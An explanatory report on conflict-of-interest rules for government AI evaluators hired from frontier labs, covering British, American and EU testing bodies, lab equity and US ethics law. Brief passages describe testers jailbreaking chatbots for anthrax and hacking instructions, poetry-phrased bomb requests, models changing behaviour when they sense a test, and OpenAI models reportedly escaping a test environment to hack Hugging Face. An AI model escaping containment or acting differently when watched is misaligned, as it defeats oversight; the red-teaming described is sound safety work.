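# Conflict-of-interest rules for government AI evaluators recruited from frontier labs

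## Who tests frontier AI for governments, and why do they hire from the labs?

Governments have begun running their own tests of the most capable AI models, often before public release, and they recruit many of their testers from the companies that build those models. These companies, known as frontier labs, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. An evaluator is anyone who designs, runs or signs off a government's tests, whether as an employee, a secondee on loan from another employer, an adviser or a contractor. A conflict of interest is a private interest or tie that could influence how an official does public work, or that others could reasonably suspect of doing so. An evaluator who holds shares in a lab has a conflict of interest, and so does one who hopes to work for a lab next year, though less obviously.

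Conflict-of-interest rules long predate AI. They cover what officials may own, which work they must stay out of and which jobs they may take when they leave. They are awkward to apply to AI testing because only a handful of companies make the products being tested, few people know how to test them, and governments compete with those companies to hire the same people.

### The British, American and European bodies

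Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced Britain's AI Safety Institute at a summit in November 2023. It became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In May 2026 The New York Times reported, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, that the institute had roughly 100 staff and £360m in government backing.

Until July 2026, AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that month, abolished DSIT as a separate department and set up an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Tech.eu reported that responsibility for AISI would move to the new office (*UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches*, 2026). That office also houses the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which Lord Vallance chairs and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads. The consultancy Verdantix wrote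 that the Taskforce itself was taking over AISI (*Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office*, 2026). Under either arrangement, AISI is much closer to the prime minister than it was in DSIT.

AISI has no regulatory power. It sees models before release because the labs agree to hand them over, and that access is not guaranteed. In October 2026 AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Earlier reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. AISI had also said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model.

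AISI produces advice, which labs use to repair their safeguards and ministers use to make policy. At the end of November, its directors warned the prime minister in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by de Zoete and Burnikell. Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee as he called for a G20 agreement on AI, according to The Straits Times article *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Because AISI depends on the labs' goodwill, the institute as a whole also has a reason to stay on good terms with them, which rules about individual officials' shares do not address.

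The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the center's tasks include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. In autumn 2026 the center was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order in late September had directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar explained in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Most writing on the center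 predates this change and uses CAISI.

CAISI is much smaller than AISI. In November 2026 the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, put its allocation at $10m a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer, in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, reached about $15m for the year by adding half of a two-year federal loan, and put AISI's funding at almost six times that and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. Both funding ratios imply an AISI budget of roughly $80m to $90m a year, so the £360m must cover several years. If AISI has about 100 people, CAISI has perhaps thirty.

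CAISI also has no permanent director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. According to the Financial Express article *Who is Arvind Raman?*, Arvind Raman then became acting director while still running the office above CAISI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, the CNA article *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there outright. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

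CAISI's findings can inform a decision about releasing a model, but they are not binding. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI had apparently tested the model in question days before it went offline, but Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence and that a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders decided the outcome.

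The AI Office, by contrast, is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which people can put to many different uses, under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and back those demands with fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The 36 people in that title are the Office's evaluation unit. By early October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing The New York Times, put the Office's safety unit at about 40 people and said the technical expertise for enforcement was still being developed.

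According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office begins with a request for information and can carry out its own evaluation under Article 92 of the Act if the answers fall short. Fines and removal from the market come after that. The first requests went out in August 2026, on the 29th according to Mondaq and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, and campaigners were still urging it to carry out evaluations, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

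So a European evaluator's finding could support a fine, and a company facing one has good reason to look for the evaluator's conflicts of interest. But the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. When OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Uuk noted that it was unclear how enforcement would apply. For now, government testing before release is mostly a British and American practice.

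### How a pre-release test works

To start a test, the lab gives the government's testers access to an unreleased version of the model. It does not usually explain how it made the model. According to The New York Times, AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, so they have to test the models from the outside.

The testers then choose tasks for the model in each area of risk they cover. AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. One of its tasks is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The choice of tasks limits what a test can find. A model will look harmless if the tasks are all far too hard for it, or if they leave out the one dangerous thing it does well.

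The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do when it refuses or underperforms at first. The New York Times watched an AISI team try to get a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot. The testers asked for a list of ingredients in several ways, and the chatbot refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them the materials, the equipment and step-by-step instructions. The same team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips.

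Those six hours matter for the question of bias because a team that stopped after five would have honestly reported that the safeguards held. Elicitation has no natural stopping point, so the evaluator decides when to stop, and a halfhearted attempt leaves much the same record as a thorough attempt on a safe model. If a conflict of interest does distort evaluations, the distortion would probably be hardest to detect in how hard evaluators try.

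Scoring an AI evaluation takes human judgement. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A scorer who checks only whether the booking is correct will pass an agent that made a serious mistake on the way, and only a reading of every step will catch it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, a problem AISI is studying. A person then has to judge whether a low score reflects the model's ability or its response to being tested.

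After testing, someone has to write up the results, and the wording affects how serious a risk sounds. AISI wrote in its letter to Burnham that it believed AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, but that it remained "highly uncertain". Without that qualification the warning would sound more alarming, and with the qualification first it would sound much weaker. The results usually go to the lab before they are made public. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (the group that simulates attacks), told The New York Times that the companies try to fix the problem and then report back. This is useful, but it also means that evaluators work alongside the people whose product they are judging.

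The last decision is whether and when to publish, and someone more senior often makes it. AISI released its findings on the first Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced the model, but it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. According to Transformer, CAISI has published no model assessments since June 2026, when the administration stopped it from doing so. Publication also guards against bias, because outside researchers can question the choice of tasks or rerun them. When reports stay secret, preventing bias depends more on rules about who may do the testing.

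Parliament has also had some trouble getting access to AISI. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director in a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026).

### Why the testers come from the labs

People can do this work without having worked at a lab. Davies joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in May 2026, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Academics in Italy got bomb-making instructions out of a model by phrasing the request as poetry.

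Most of the relevant experience builds up inside the labs. Their staff work with each new model before anyone else does, and their safety teams work on the same problems as the government's testers. Lab staff also know how the models are trained. The companies do not give AISI that information, so a recruit who has helped train a frontier model brings knowledge that a government tester could not otherwise get. Few other employers can offer the same experience, and governments cannot match the labs' pay.

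The best-documented recruits are American. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work at OpenAI on model alignment (making models act as their developers intend), and Burns came from Anthropic. This kind of hiring brings in technical talent, and Transformer described CAISI as widely thought to have some of the strongest in Washington. AISI's staff include alumni of OpenAI and Google. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, came from technology investing and was an early backer of Anthropic.

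### Three kinds of conflict and four remedies

The easiest tie to see is financial. Lab employees commonly receive part of their pay in shares, which a recruit may still hold when they join the government. Hogarth's case shows the possible scale. Anthropic was worth about $4bn at the beginning of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900bn, according to The New York Times. An evaluator with a stake in a company growing that fast would have a direct financial interest in its tests going well and its competitors' tests going badly.

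Loyalty to a former employer is harder to identify than a financial interest, and selling shares doesn't remove it. An evaluator may have spent years with the people who built the model, may share their view of what counts as dangerous, and may not want to embarrass them. Someone who left a lab on bad terms may instead be biased against it.

The hope of a future job at a lab can also create a conflict of interest. Some AISI staff call their time in government a "tour of duty", a phrase that suggests going back afterwards. Refusing every applicant from the labs wouldn't remove this conflict, because a graduate who has never worked for a lab may want to, and labs would like to hire good evaluators.

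Critics of CAISI's closer ties to the White House worry that officials could alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Such political pressure may well threaten CAISI's independence more than anyone's shareholdings do, but rules on private interests do not cover it.

Governments have four basic remedies for officials' private interests. One is disclosure, in which the official declares the interest to the employer or the public. Disclosure doesn't remove the interest, but it lets others watch for bias and decide whether a stronger remedy is needed. It works better for shares than for friendships, which few forms cover in useful detail.

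Recusal means staying out of a piece of work because of a conflict. It works when an evaluator has a tie to one company and somebody else can do the work. A team of thirty may not always have somebody else available when a few labs account for most of the testing.

Divestment means selling or giving up a holding to end the conflict. Hogarth divested his Anthropic stake after he joined, and called the choice "expensive". Divestment removes the financial tie completely but does not change the other two.

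A cooling-off period bars or restricts a former official from taking certain jobs or making certain contacts for a fixed time after leaving a post. It most directly addresses the conflict of interest that comes from hoping for a future job at a lab. But it only delays the move, so an evaluator who is able to wait can still hope for a job there.

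## What does a former lab employee still own?

Recruits who leave a lab for a government job normally keep the equity (shares or rights to shares) they have already earned. Divestment only works if they can sell it, and how easily they can do that depends on its form and on whether the lab's shares trade on a stock exchange.

### How labs pay in equity

An option is a right to buy a share at a price the company fixes when it grants the option. If the share later becomes worth more, the holder can still buy it at the fixed price and gain the difference. Anthropic's outstanding options let holders buy shares at an average price of $2.89, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which drew on the company's filing for its stock market listing. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, which made the average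 option worth about $80.

A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share later, free of charge, once they have met certain conditions. The usual condition is time in the job. Private companies often also require that the company first list or find a buyer, so an employee can work for years without owning any shares. Anthropic's units seem to have carried such a condition, because the company would have recorded $2.9bn of expense for them if it had listed on 30 June.

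OpenAI used to give its staff profit participation units, which were claims on a share of the company's future profits rather than ordinary shares. Since the company restructured in October 2025, all its equity holders have owned the same type of traditional stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

All these grants vest, meaning the employee earns them gradually. On a common four-year schedule in the technology industry, a quarter of the grant vests at the end of the first year and the rest vests monthly or quarterly. Someone who leaves after three years keeps three-quarters and usually forfeits the rest. Many companies also cancel vested options that a former employee doesn't exercise within a few months. Exercising them costs money, and tax can come due before the holder is able to sell any shares.

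On 30 June 2026 Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2bn, of which $50.1bn had vested. The vested options average more than $9m for each of the 5,300 people who worked there in September. Individual holdings vary enormously, since most of the staff joined after 2024, and some of the options may belong to people who have left. Still, a recruit with a few million dollars of lab shares would not be unusual.

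### Selling before a listing

Shares in a private company are hard to sell because the company usually has to approve any transfer and there is no public price. Labs have dealt with this through tender offers, in which the company, or investors it has arranged, buys shares from staff at a set price. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) reports that OpenAI has held three since late 2024. The first valued the company at $157bn, the second at $500bn and the third, in 2026, at $852bn. The third was also open to former employees.

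The company decides who may sell and how much. In the $500bn sale, OpenAI let each person sell up to $30m of shares held for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. More than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6bn of shares. About 75 of them hit the limit, so they sold roughly $2.25bn, a third of the total, and many probably had more to sell. Anthropic completed a tender offer in April 2026, worth $4.66bn at $25.91 a share. By June, staff of the two companies had cashed out $14bn, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026).

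These are large sums, but the sales are infrequent and irregular. If a government gives a recruit three months to sell private shares, the recruit may have to wait longer than that for the lab's next sale.

### OpenAI's 2024 dispute over vested equity

Control over private shares also gives a company power over the people who hold them. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the month before, refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth.

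Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel equity or keep holders out of tender offers. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

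If Altman's account is right, nobody lost vested equity. But anyone who believed the threat had a good reason to keep quiet, and an evaluator in that position would have had to weigh an honest report on an OpenAI model against much of their savings. Ordinary disclosure forms cover only what officials own, so they would have to cover signed agreements as well to reveal this conflict.

### Anthropic has listed and OpenAI has not

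Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) put its value that day at about $2tn. Two weeks later the share price reached a record $122.18, but CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* (2026) gave a market value of only $1.63tn. The two figures probably count different shares. The lower one implies about 13bn shares, while the higher one fits about 18bn, which would include options and other rights that holders have not yet turned into shares. An individual holder can ignore the difference and look at the price per share.

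OpenAI is still private. It has delayed its listing to the first half of 2027 and is seeking new money at a $1.25tn valuation, down from the $1.4tn or more it wanted in September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which has long been publicly traded, so its former staff typically hold ordinary public shares. SpaceX, which owns the lab that makes the Grok models, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

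When a company goes public, early holders usually agree to a lock-up, a promise not to sell their shares for a fixed period. Anthropic's lock-up covers former employees as well as current ones. Eligible holders could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 annual results. The remaining shares are released in stages, the last no later than 365 days after the prospectus, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which is based on a version of the prospectus from before the offering was enlarged. Someone who left Anthropic for a government job in December 2026 might therefore be unable to sell a large part of their shares for months, even if they wanted to.

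After the first two windows, most of Anthropic's own staff may sell shares only under a plan that fixes the number, price and date in advance. They must draw up the plan at least 30 days before the sale, or 60 days for many, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The rule is meant to stop them from trading on what they have just learned at work.

An evaluator who has just watched an unreleased model fail a safety test knows something that investors do not. If they then sell their shares in the company that made it, the sale will look like insider trading, and may be insider trading, even if they sold to end a conflict of interest. It is much safer to sell the shares, or commit to a fixed plan for selling them, before the first test.

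Listing also affects legal exemptions, because some American exemptions for small holdings cover only publicly traded shares. Those exemptions can now help a former Anthropic employee but not a former OpenAI employee. American law offers tax relief to some officials who have to sell.

### How a small grant becomes a large conflict

Suppose an early employee's stake was worth $20,000 at the start of 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4bn. A private funding round in May 2026 valued the company at $965bn, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, which cited CNBC. At the listing price of $83 a share, it was worth about $1.5tn, counting all rights to shares. That is 375 times its value in early 2023, so a stake that grew at the same rate would have been worth $7.5m.

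The real figure would be lower, because Anthropic issued new shares as it raised money, which reduced existing holders' percentage of the company. If we assume the employee's percentage halved over those years, the stake would have been worth about $2.4m in May 2026 and $3.75m at the listing. Even if the percentage had fallen by four-fifths, the original $20,000 would have become $1.5m at the listing.

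Using prices per share avoids guesswork. A former employee with 36,000 Anthropic shares, for example, would have paid about $104,000 for them at the average option price.

| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Value of 36,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| April, tender offer | $25.91 | $0.93m |
| November, listing price | $83.00 | $2.99m |
| 25 November, lowest price | $73.85 | $2.66m |
| 3 December, record price | $122.18 | $4.40m |

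This person would have gained about $1.7m in the eight days between the last two rows. The 9.3% rise on 3 December alone would have been worth about $370,000 to them, more than most government evaluators could expect to earn in a year.

A government test might not move the price nearly as much. Share prices change for many reasons, and investors may never hear of a confidential test. A bad result would most plausibly lower the price by delaying an important model, either because the lab held it back or because a government restricted it. If the delay took even 1% off the share price, an evaluator with $3m of shares would lose $30,000. The evaluator may well be honest enough to ignore that, but most conflict rules are meant to cover a possible loss of this size without judging anyone's honesty.

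### Why shares in one lab matter when testing another

The same shares give their owner an interest in tests of other labs' models. The labs sell similar products to many of the same customers, so one lab often benefits when another has trouble. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue grew by 45% that quarter, which he considered slow by its standards. He attributed this partly to a rough patch in model quality relative to its rivals, at a time when OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If a government test had delayed Astra, Anthropic's shareholders would probably have benefited.

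An evaluator with Anthropic shares therefore has a reason to be too harsh on an OpenAI model, which is the reverse of the usual worry. But a frightening result for one model might also lead to new rules for the whole industry, or make investors sell shares in all AI companies at once, and then the same evaluator would be better off if the OpenAI model passed. So even a supervisor who knows exactly what an evaluator owns can't correct for the bias by assuming it always points in one direction.

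Some large companies also own parts of several labs. Microsoft received a 27% stake in OpenAI, worth around $135bn, in the restructuring of October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft and Google later bought Anthropic shares in a private sale that accompanied the listing. Google is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers, with cloud computing contracts worth $111bn. A former Google DeepMind employee with Alphabet shares thus has a small interest in Anthropic's success as well as an obvious one in Google's own models. Alphabet has so many other businesses that the Anthropic part would be unlikely to sway anyone, but a conflict rule still has to settle how far along such chains of ownership an official must look.

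### Holdings that are easy to miss

A spouse's shares affect the household's wealth as much as the evaluator's own do. They can also be harder to deal with, because the spouse has not taken a government job and may not want to sell. If the spouse still works at a lab, new shares will vest every few months, so a single sale won't end the conflict. The spouse's salary and career also depend on the lab.

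An evaluator on secondment from a lab is still its employee, and their unvested grants may continue to vest while they test the lab's models. These grants are easy to leave off a disclosure form because employees usually forfeit them when they leave a company. Other recruits take a leave of absence, or have an understanding that the lab will restore what they gave up if they return. These arrangements can be worth more than the vested shares, and the evaluator loses them by falling out with the lab.

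A former lab employee may also own part of a lab through a fund. A venture fund pools money from several investors to buy stakes in young companies, and its name may not show that it owns part of a lab. An investor in the fund typically can't order it to sell that stake and may have to wait years to get out. This matters most for former investors such as Ian Hogarth, who had to divest more than one kind of holding. Ordinary index funds are a milder problem. They can now buy Anthropic's shares on the open market, so an official with a pension may own a little of the company without choosing to. That holding is normally tiny and one of hundreds in the fund.

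Charitable pledges are more difficult, and they are common at Anthropic. Each of its seven co-founders has pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy. Together they own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150bn at the listing price, so the pledges cover about $120bn. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable statements of intent. A founder still owns the pledged shares until they hand them over.

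Other employees have also pledged shares to charity. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company gives staff Class E stock, which has no economic value but carries votes on certain limited matters. Employees receive this stock almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged, according to thezvi. A pledge can therefore give an employee some influence over the company.

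Someone who has pledged most of their shares still has a financial interest in them until the gift is complete. The pledge does reduce the concern about greed, perhaps decisively if it is binding, but less so if it is revocable. Even a sincere donor may care a great deal about the cause, which gets twice as much if the shares double in price. The donor can remove the financial interest by completing the gift, ideally to a charity that will sell the shares and that the donor does not control.

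### An invented evaluator

The American, British and European rules are easier to compare by applying them to one hypothetical evaluator, Ruth. She worked at a frontier lab, Lab A, for three years and has just left to test AI models for a government. She owns $3m of vested Lab A shares, and her unvested grants lapsed when she left. Her husband works at a competing lab, Lab B, which pays him partly in equity.

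Ruth's first assignment is to test Lab A's new model before its release. Her shares will probably gain if the model passes, while her husband's may gain if it fails. These interests don't cancel out, because her supervisor can't know which weighs more with her. She also knows many of the people who built the model.

Eighteen months after she joins the government, Lab A offers her a job and she would like to take it.

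## What must a US evaluator sell, disclose or stay out of?

No general US law forbids federal employees to own shares in the companies their agency deals with. They may usually keep their shares as long as they stay out of work that would affect the shares' value. But testing the labs' models is most of an evaluator's job, so an evaluator whose lab shares rule out that work may have to sell them.

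The rules consist of criminal statutes and of regulations that the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) writes for the whole executive branch. They apply to CAISI's staff as Commerce Department employees.

### Financial disclosure

A recruit normally has to file a financial disclosure report within 30 days of starting. Senior officials and most political appointees file a public report. More junior staff file a confidential one if their work could affect outside companies economically, as testing an AI model could. For experts outside the ordinary federal pay scale, which report they file depends on salary, so a well-paid evaluator may have to file publicly even if they manage no one.

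Under the federal regulation *5 CFR Part 2634*, a public report covers property, income, purchases and sales, debts, outside positions, and agreements and arrangements. Filers give the value of each asset as a range. The confidential form has no space for values, so an ethics official reading Ruth's would see that she owned Lab A shares but would have to ask whether they were worth $5,000 or $3m. Both forms include the holdings of a spouse and dependent children.

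Filers must report certain agreements, including a leave of absence from a former employer, continued participation in its benefit plans and a promise of a future job. A lab's agreement to restore forfeited shares to someone who returns should therefore appear on the form. A promise never to criticise the lab, like the one disputed at OpenAI in 2024, fits none of these categories and could easily go unreported.

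### The criminal statute

The central rule, section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for a federal employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful violation. A prosecutor does not have to show that the employee favoured anyone or did the work badly.

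Some other people's and organisations' interests count as the employee's own: those of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner in a business, any organisation the employee works for or helps to run, and anyone the employee is negotiating with about a job. The interests of parents, adult children and friends do not count.

Under the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the interest. An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the government's action and the change in value, and predictable if it is a real possibility rather than a speculative one. The amount is irrelevant, so a 1% fall in the value of Ruth's shares would be enough.

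Personal participation includes actively supervising a subordinate, so a team leader can't avoid the rule by delegating the test. Participation is substantial if it is significant to the matter, and taking part in a single critical step may be enough. Choosing the tasks, deciding when to stop elicitation and approving the report all seem to qualify as substantial, while keeping the servers running probably does not.

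### Is testing a model a particular matter?

Section 208 applies only to a "particular matter", the legal term for government work focused on specific persons or a distinct group of them. The statute's examples include contracts, applications, claims and accusations, none of which closely resembles a voluntary safety test. One can reasonably argue that CAISI's tests fall outside the rule because its findings are not binding and its reports may not change anybody's decision.

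A test of one company's model is better read as a particular matter. CAISI tests a single product under an agreement with the company that makes it, and reports on that product. This work seems clearly focused on the interests of a specific company. The statute also counts advice and recommendations as participation, so an evaluator can participate without making the final decision.

Two examples in the regulations involve product testing. In one, a Defense Department employee tests avionics made by a contractor that has just hired the employee's child. In the other, an employee leads the testing of a jet engine, and a lifelong friend runs the division that makes it. The examples suggest that OGE regards testing a company's product as work involving that company, although both concern the appearance of bias rather than section 208 itself, and the Defense Department, unlike CAISI, is a customer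 for the kind of product being tested.

A prosecutor would probably find it harder to prove a direct and predictable effect. A confidential test that leads the lab to repair one safeguard may never affect the share price, though a test that could delay a major release is more likely to. But evaluators have to decide whether to take part before they know the results, so a cautious ethics official would keep evaluators who own Lab A shares out of all tests of Lab A's models.

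Writing a general benchmark, a set of tasks for comparing any model with any other, is a less clear case. Under the regulations, a safety rule for trucks on interstate highways is a particular matter because it affects a distinct industry, but a change to the tax rules on depreciation is not. Frontier labs are a much smaller group than trucking companies, so a safety standard for frontier models would probably be a particular matter even if it named no company.

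But a benchmark becomes a standard only when somebody uses it as one. If CAISI publishes a better way to score AI agents on long tasks, any developer can use it, and the effect on one lab's share price is hard to predict. An evaluator with lab shares could probably work on such a benchmark. If the White House then required a review before release for models above a certain score, revising the benchmark would look much more like writing the truck rule.

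A comparison that ranks five named models involves five identifiable companies, even if the benchmark behind it is general. An evaluator who knows which tasks a former employer's model does badly could protect it by leaving them out of a benchmark that names no company. The law is more lenient about designing such a benchmark than about testing a named model, although the opportunity for bias may be just as large.

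It is also lenient about shares in a competitor. In another of the regulations' examples, an official and their spouse own most of a computer company. The official may not help choose a new library search system if their company bids for the contract. They may help if only a competitor bids, because the effect on their company would be "at most indirect and speculative".

By the same reasoning, an Anthropic shareholder may test an OpenAI model. This reasoning fits a market with many suppliers better than it fits frontier AI, where an ethics official could argue that the effect is direct because so few companies compete. The example weighs against that argument, but a supervisor may still assign the test to someone else for the sake of appearances.

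### Small holdings

OGE has exempted some interests from section 208 because they are too small or too remote to matter. The main exemptions for shares are in part 2640 of the ethics regulations. CAISI can't add its own exemption for lab shares, because Congress moved that power from individual agencies to OGE in 1989 (Federal Register, 1996).

| The employee's work | Publicly traded shares the household may own |
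|---|---|
| A matter involving specific companies, when the shares are in those companies | $15,000 in total |
| The same kind of matter, when the shares are in other companies it affects | $25,000 in total |
| A rule or standard for a whole group of companies | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all those affected |

Each limit applies to the combined holdings of the employee, their spouse and their minor children. The $15,000 limit was $5,000 until OGE raised it, according to the Federal Register (2002). At Anthropic's listing price of $83, an evaluator could own 180 shares and still test its models. By 3 December those shares were worth almost $22,000, and the evaluator would have had to sell 58 or stay out of the next test.

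None of these exemptions covers private shares, so a former OpenAI employee can't use them even for $500 of OpenAI stock. This is probably because a dollar limit requires a market price.

Holdings in diversified mutual funds are exempt without any limit, so an evaluator can keep ordinary pension savings in one even if the fund owns some Anthropic shares. Holdings in a fund that concentrates on one industry are exempt up to $50,000. A stake in a private venture fund has no similar exemption, so its owner has to check the companies the fund has invested in for conflicts.

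Shares in a parent company can also count, so an evaluator whose Alphabet shares exceed the limit should stay out of tests of Google DeepMind's models. Microsoft shares are a borderline case for tests of OpenAI's models, because Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI. The regulations list affiliates alongside parents and subsidiaries, but that passage does not specify how large a stake makes two companies affiliates.

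### Waivers

An employee above these limits can ask for a waiver, which is permission to do work that a conflict rule would otherwise forbid. They must describe the work and disclose the whole interest to the official responsible for their appointment. Before the work starts, that official must find in writing that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's services. The agency consults OGE beforehand when practicable and sends it a copy of the waiver. The public can also request a copy, though the agency may withhold some details.

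A waiver might suit an evaluator who owns $20,000 of private OpenAI shares and would play a small part in a test, but it would be much harder to justify for Ruth. A shortage of testers gives CAISI a reason to want a waiver for her, but it has no bearing on whether her $3m is substantial.

Part-time members of federal advisory committees can get a waiver under a looser standard. The appointing official only has to certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. An agency could use this waiver to get advice from a lab employee, but not to let one of its own full-time evaluators run a test.

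### When an agency can order a sale

An agency can order an employee to sell a holding if recusal would take away work so central that they couldn't do the job properly, or if nobody else is readily available to do that work. In the regulations' example, an Air Force employee who owns $33,778 of shares in an engine manufacturer wants a promotion to a job developing a fighter aircraft. The Air Force may make selling the shares a condition of the promotion. CAISI could probably make the same case about any evaluator with a large stake in a lab, since it has a small staff and only a few labs to test. Some other agencies ban whole classes of holdings by regulation.

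The employee must sell within a reasonable time, which is at most 90 days except in cases of unusual hardship. A lock-up, or a long wait for the next tender offer, would presumably count as hardship. An extension spares the employee an order they can't follow, but they must still stay out of the conflicting work until they have sold the shares, which limits their usefulness as an evaluator.

### Certificates of divestiture

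Selling shares that have gained a lot of value can bring a large tax bill, which section 1043 of the tax code lets some officials postpone. The official first asks OGE, through their agency, for a certificate of divestiture, which confirms that the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with a conflict-of-interest rule. They then sell the shares and, within 60 days, reinvest the proceeds in US government securities or diversified funds. They owe tax on the gain only when they sell those new investments.

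Suppose Ruth's shares cost her $200,000 for tax purposes, so her gain is $2.8m. The top federal rate on long-term gains is 20%, and high earners pay another 3.8% on investment income. At a combined 23.8%, she would owe $666,400 and have $2,333,600 left to invest. Her actual federal bill would be slightly lower, because a lower rate applies to part of the gain, but she might also owe state tax.

With a certificate, she can invest the whole $3m. Her new fund keeps the old tax cost of $200,000, so the gain will still be taxable when she sells. If she sold the fund the next day, she would owe the full $666,400.

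The benefit comes from investing the postponed tax. If her money grows by 5% a year for ten years and she then sells everything at the same tax rate, she ends up with about $3.77m after tax, compared with about $3.45m without the certificate. The certificate is therefore worth roughly $320,000 to her, or a little under half of the original tax bill. If she spent $500,000 of the proceeds and reinvested only $2.5m, she would immediately owe $119,000 in tax on the $500,000.

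Part-time advisers with the status of special government employees can't get a certificate of divestiture. Nor can a recruit who has not yet joined the government, even if the job offer depends on selling. An official who sells before applying also loses the capital gains tax deferral, according to the eCFR. These rules penalise a conscientious recruit who sells everything the week before starting, and may also penalise one whose lab holds a tender offer that week.

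A certificate doesn't cover income that counts as pay, such as the value of restricted stock units when they turn into shares. Spouses can also get one, so Ruth's husband could use it for his Lab B shares.

### Former employers and parting payments

Once Ruth has sold her Lab A shares, section 208 no longer bars her from evaluating Lab A's models, but section 2635.502 of the ethics regulations covers her recent job there. For one year after leaving an employer, an official should stay out of a particular matter involving that employer if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. The year starts when the official resigns from the old job, so a recruit who takes four months off between jobs has eight months left when the new one begins.

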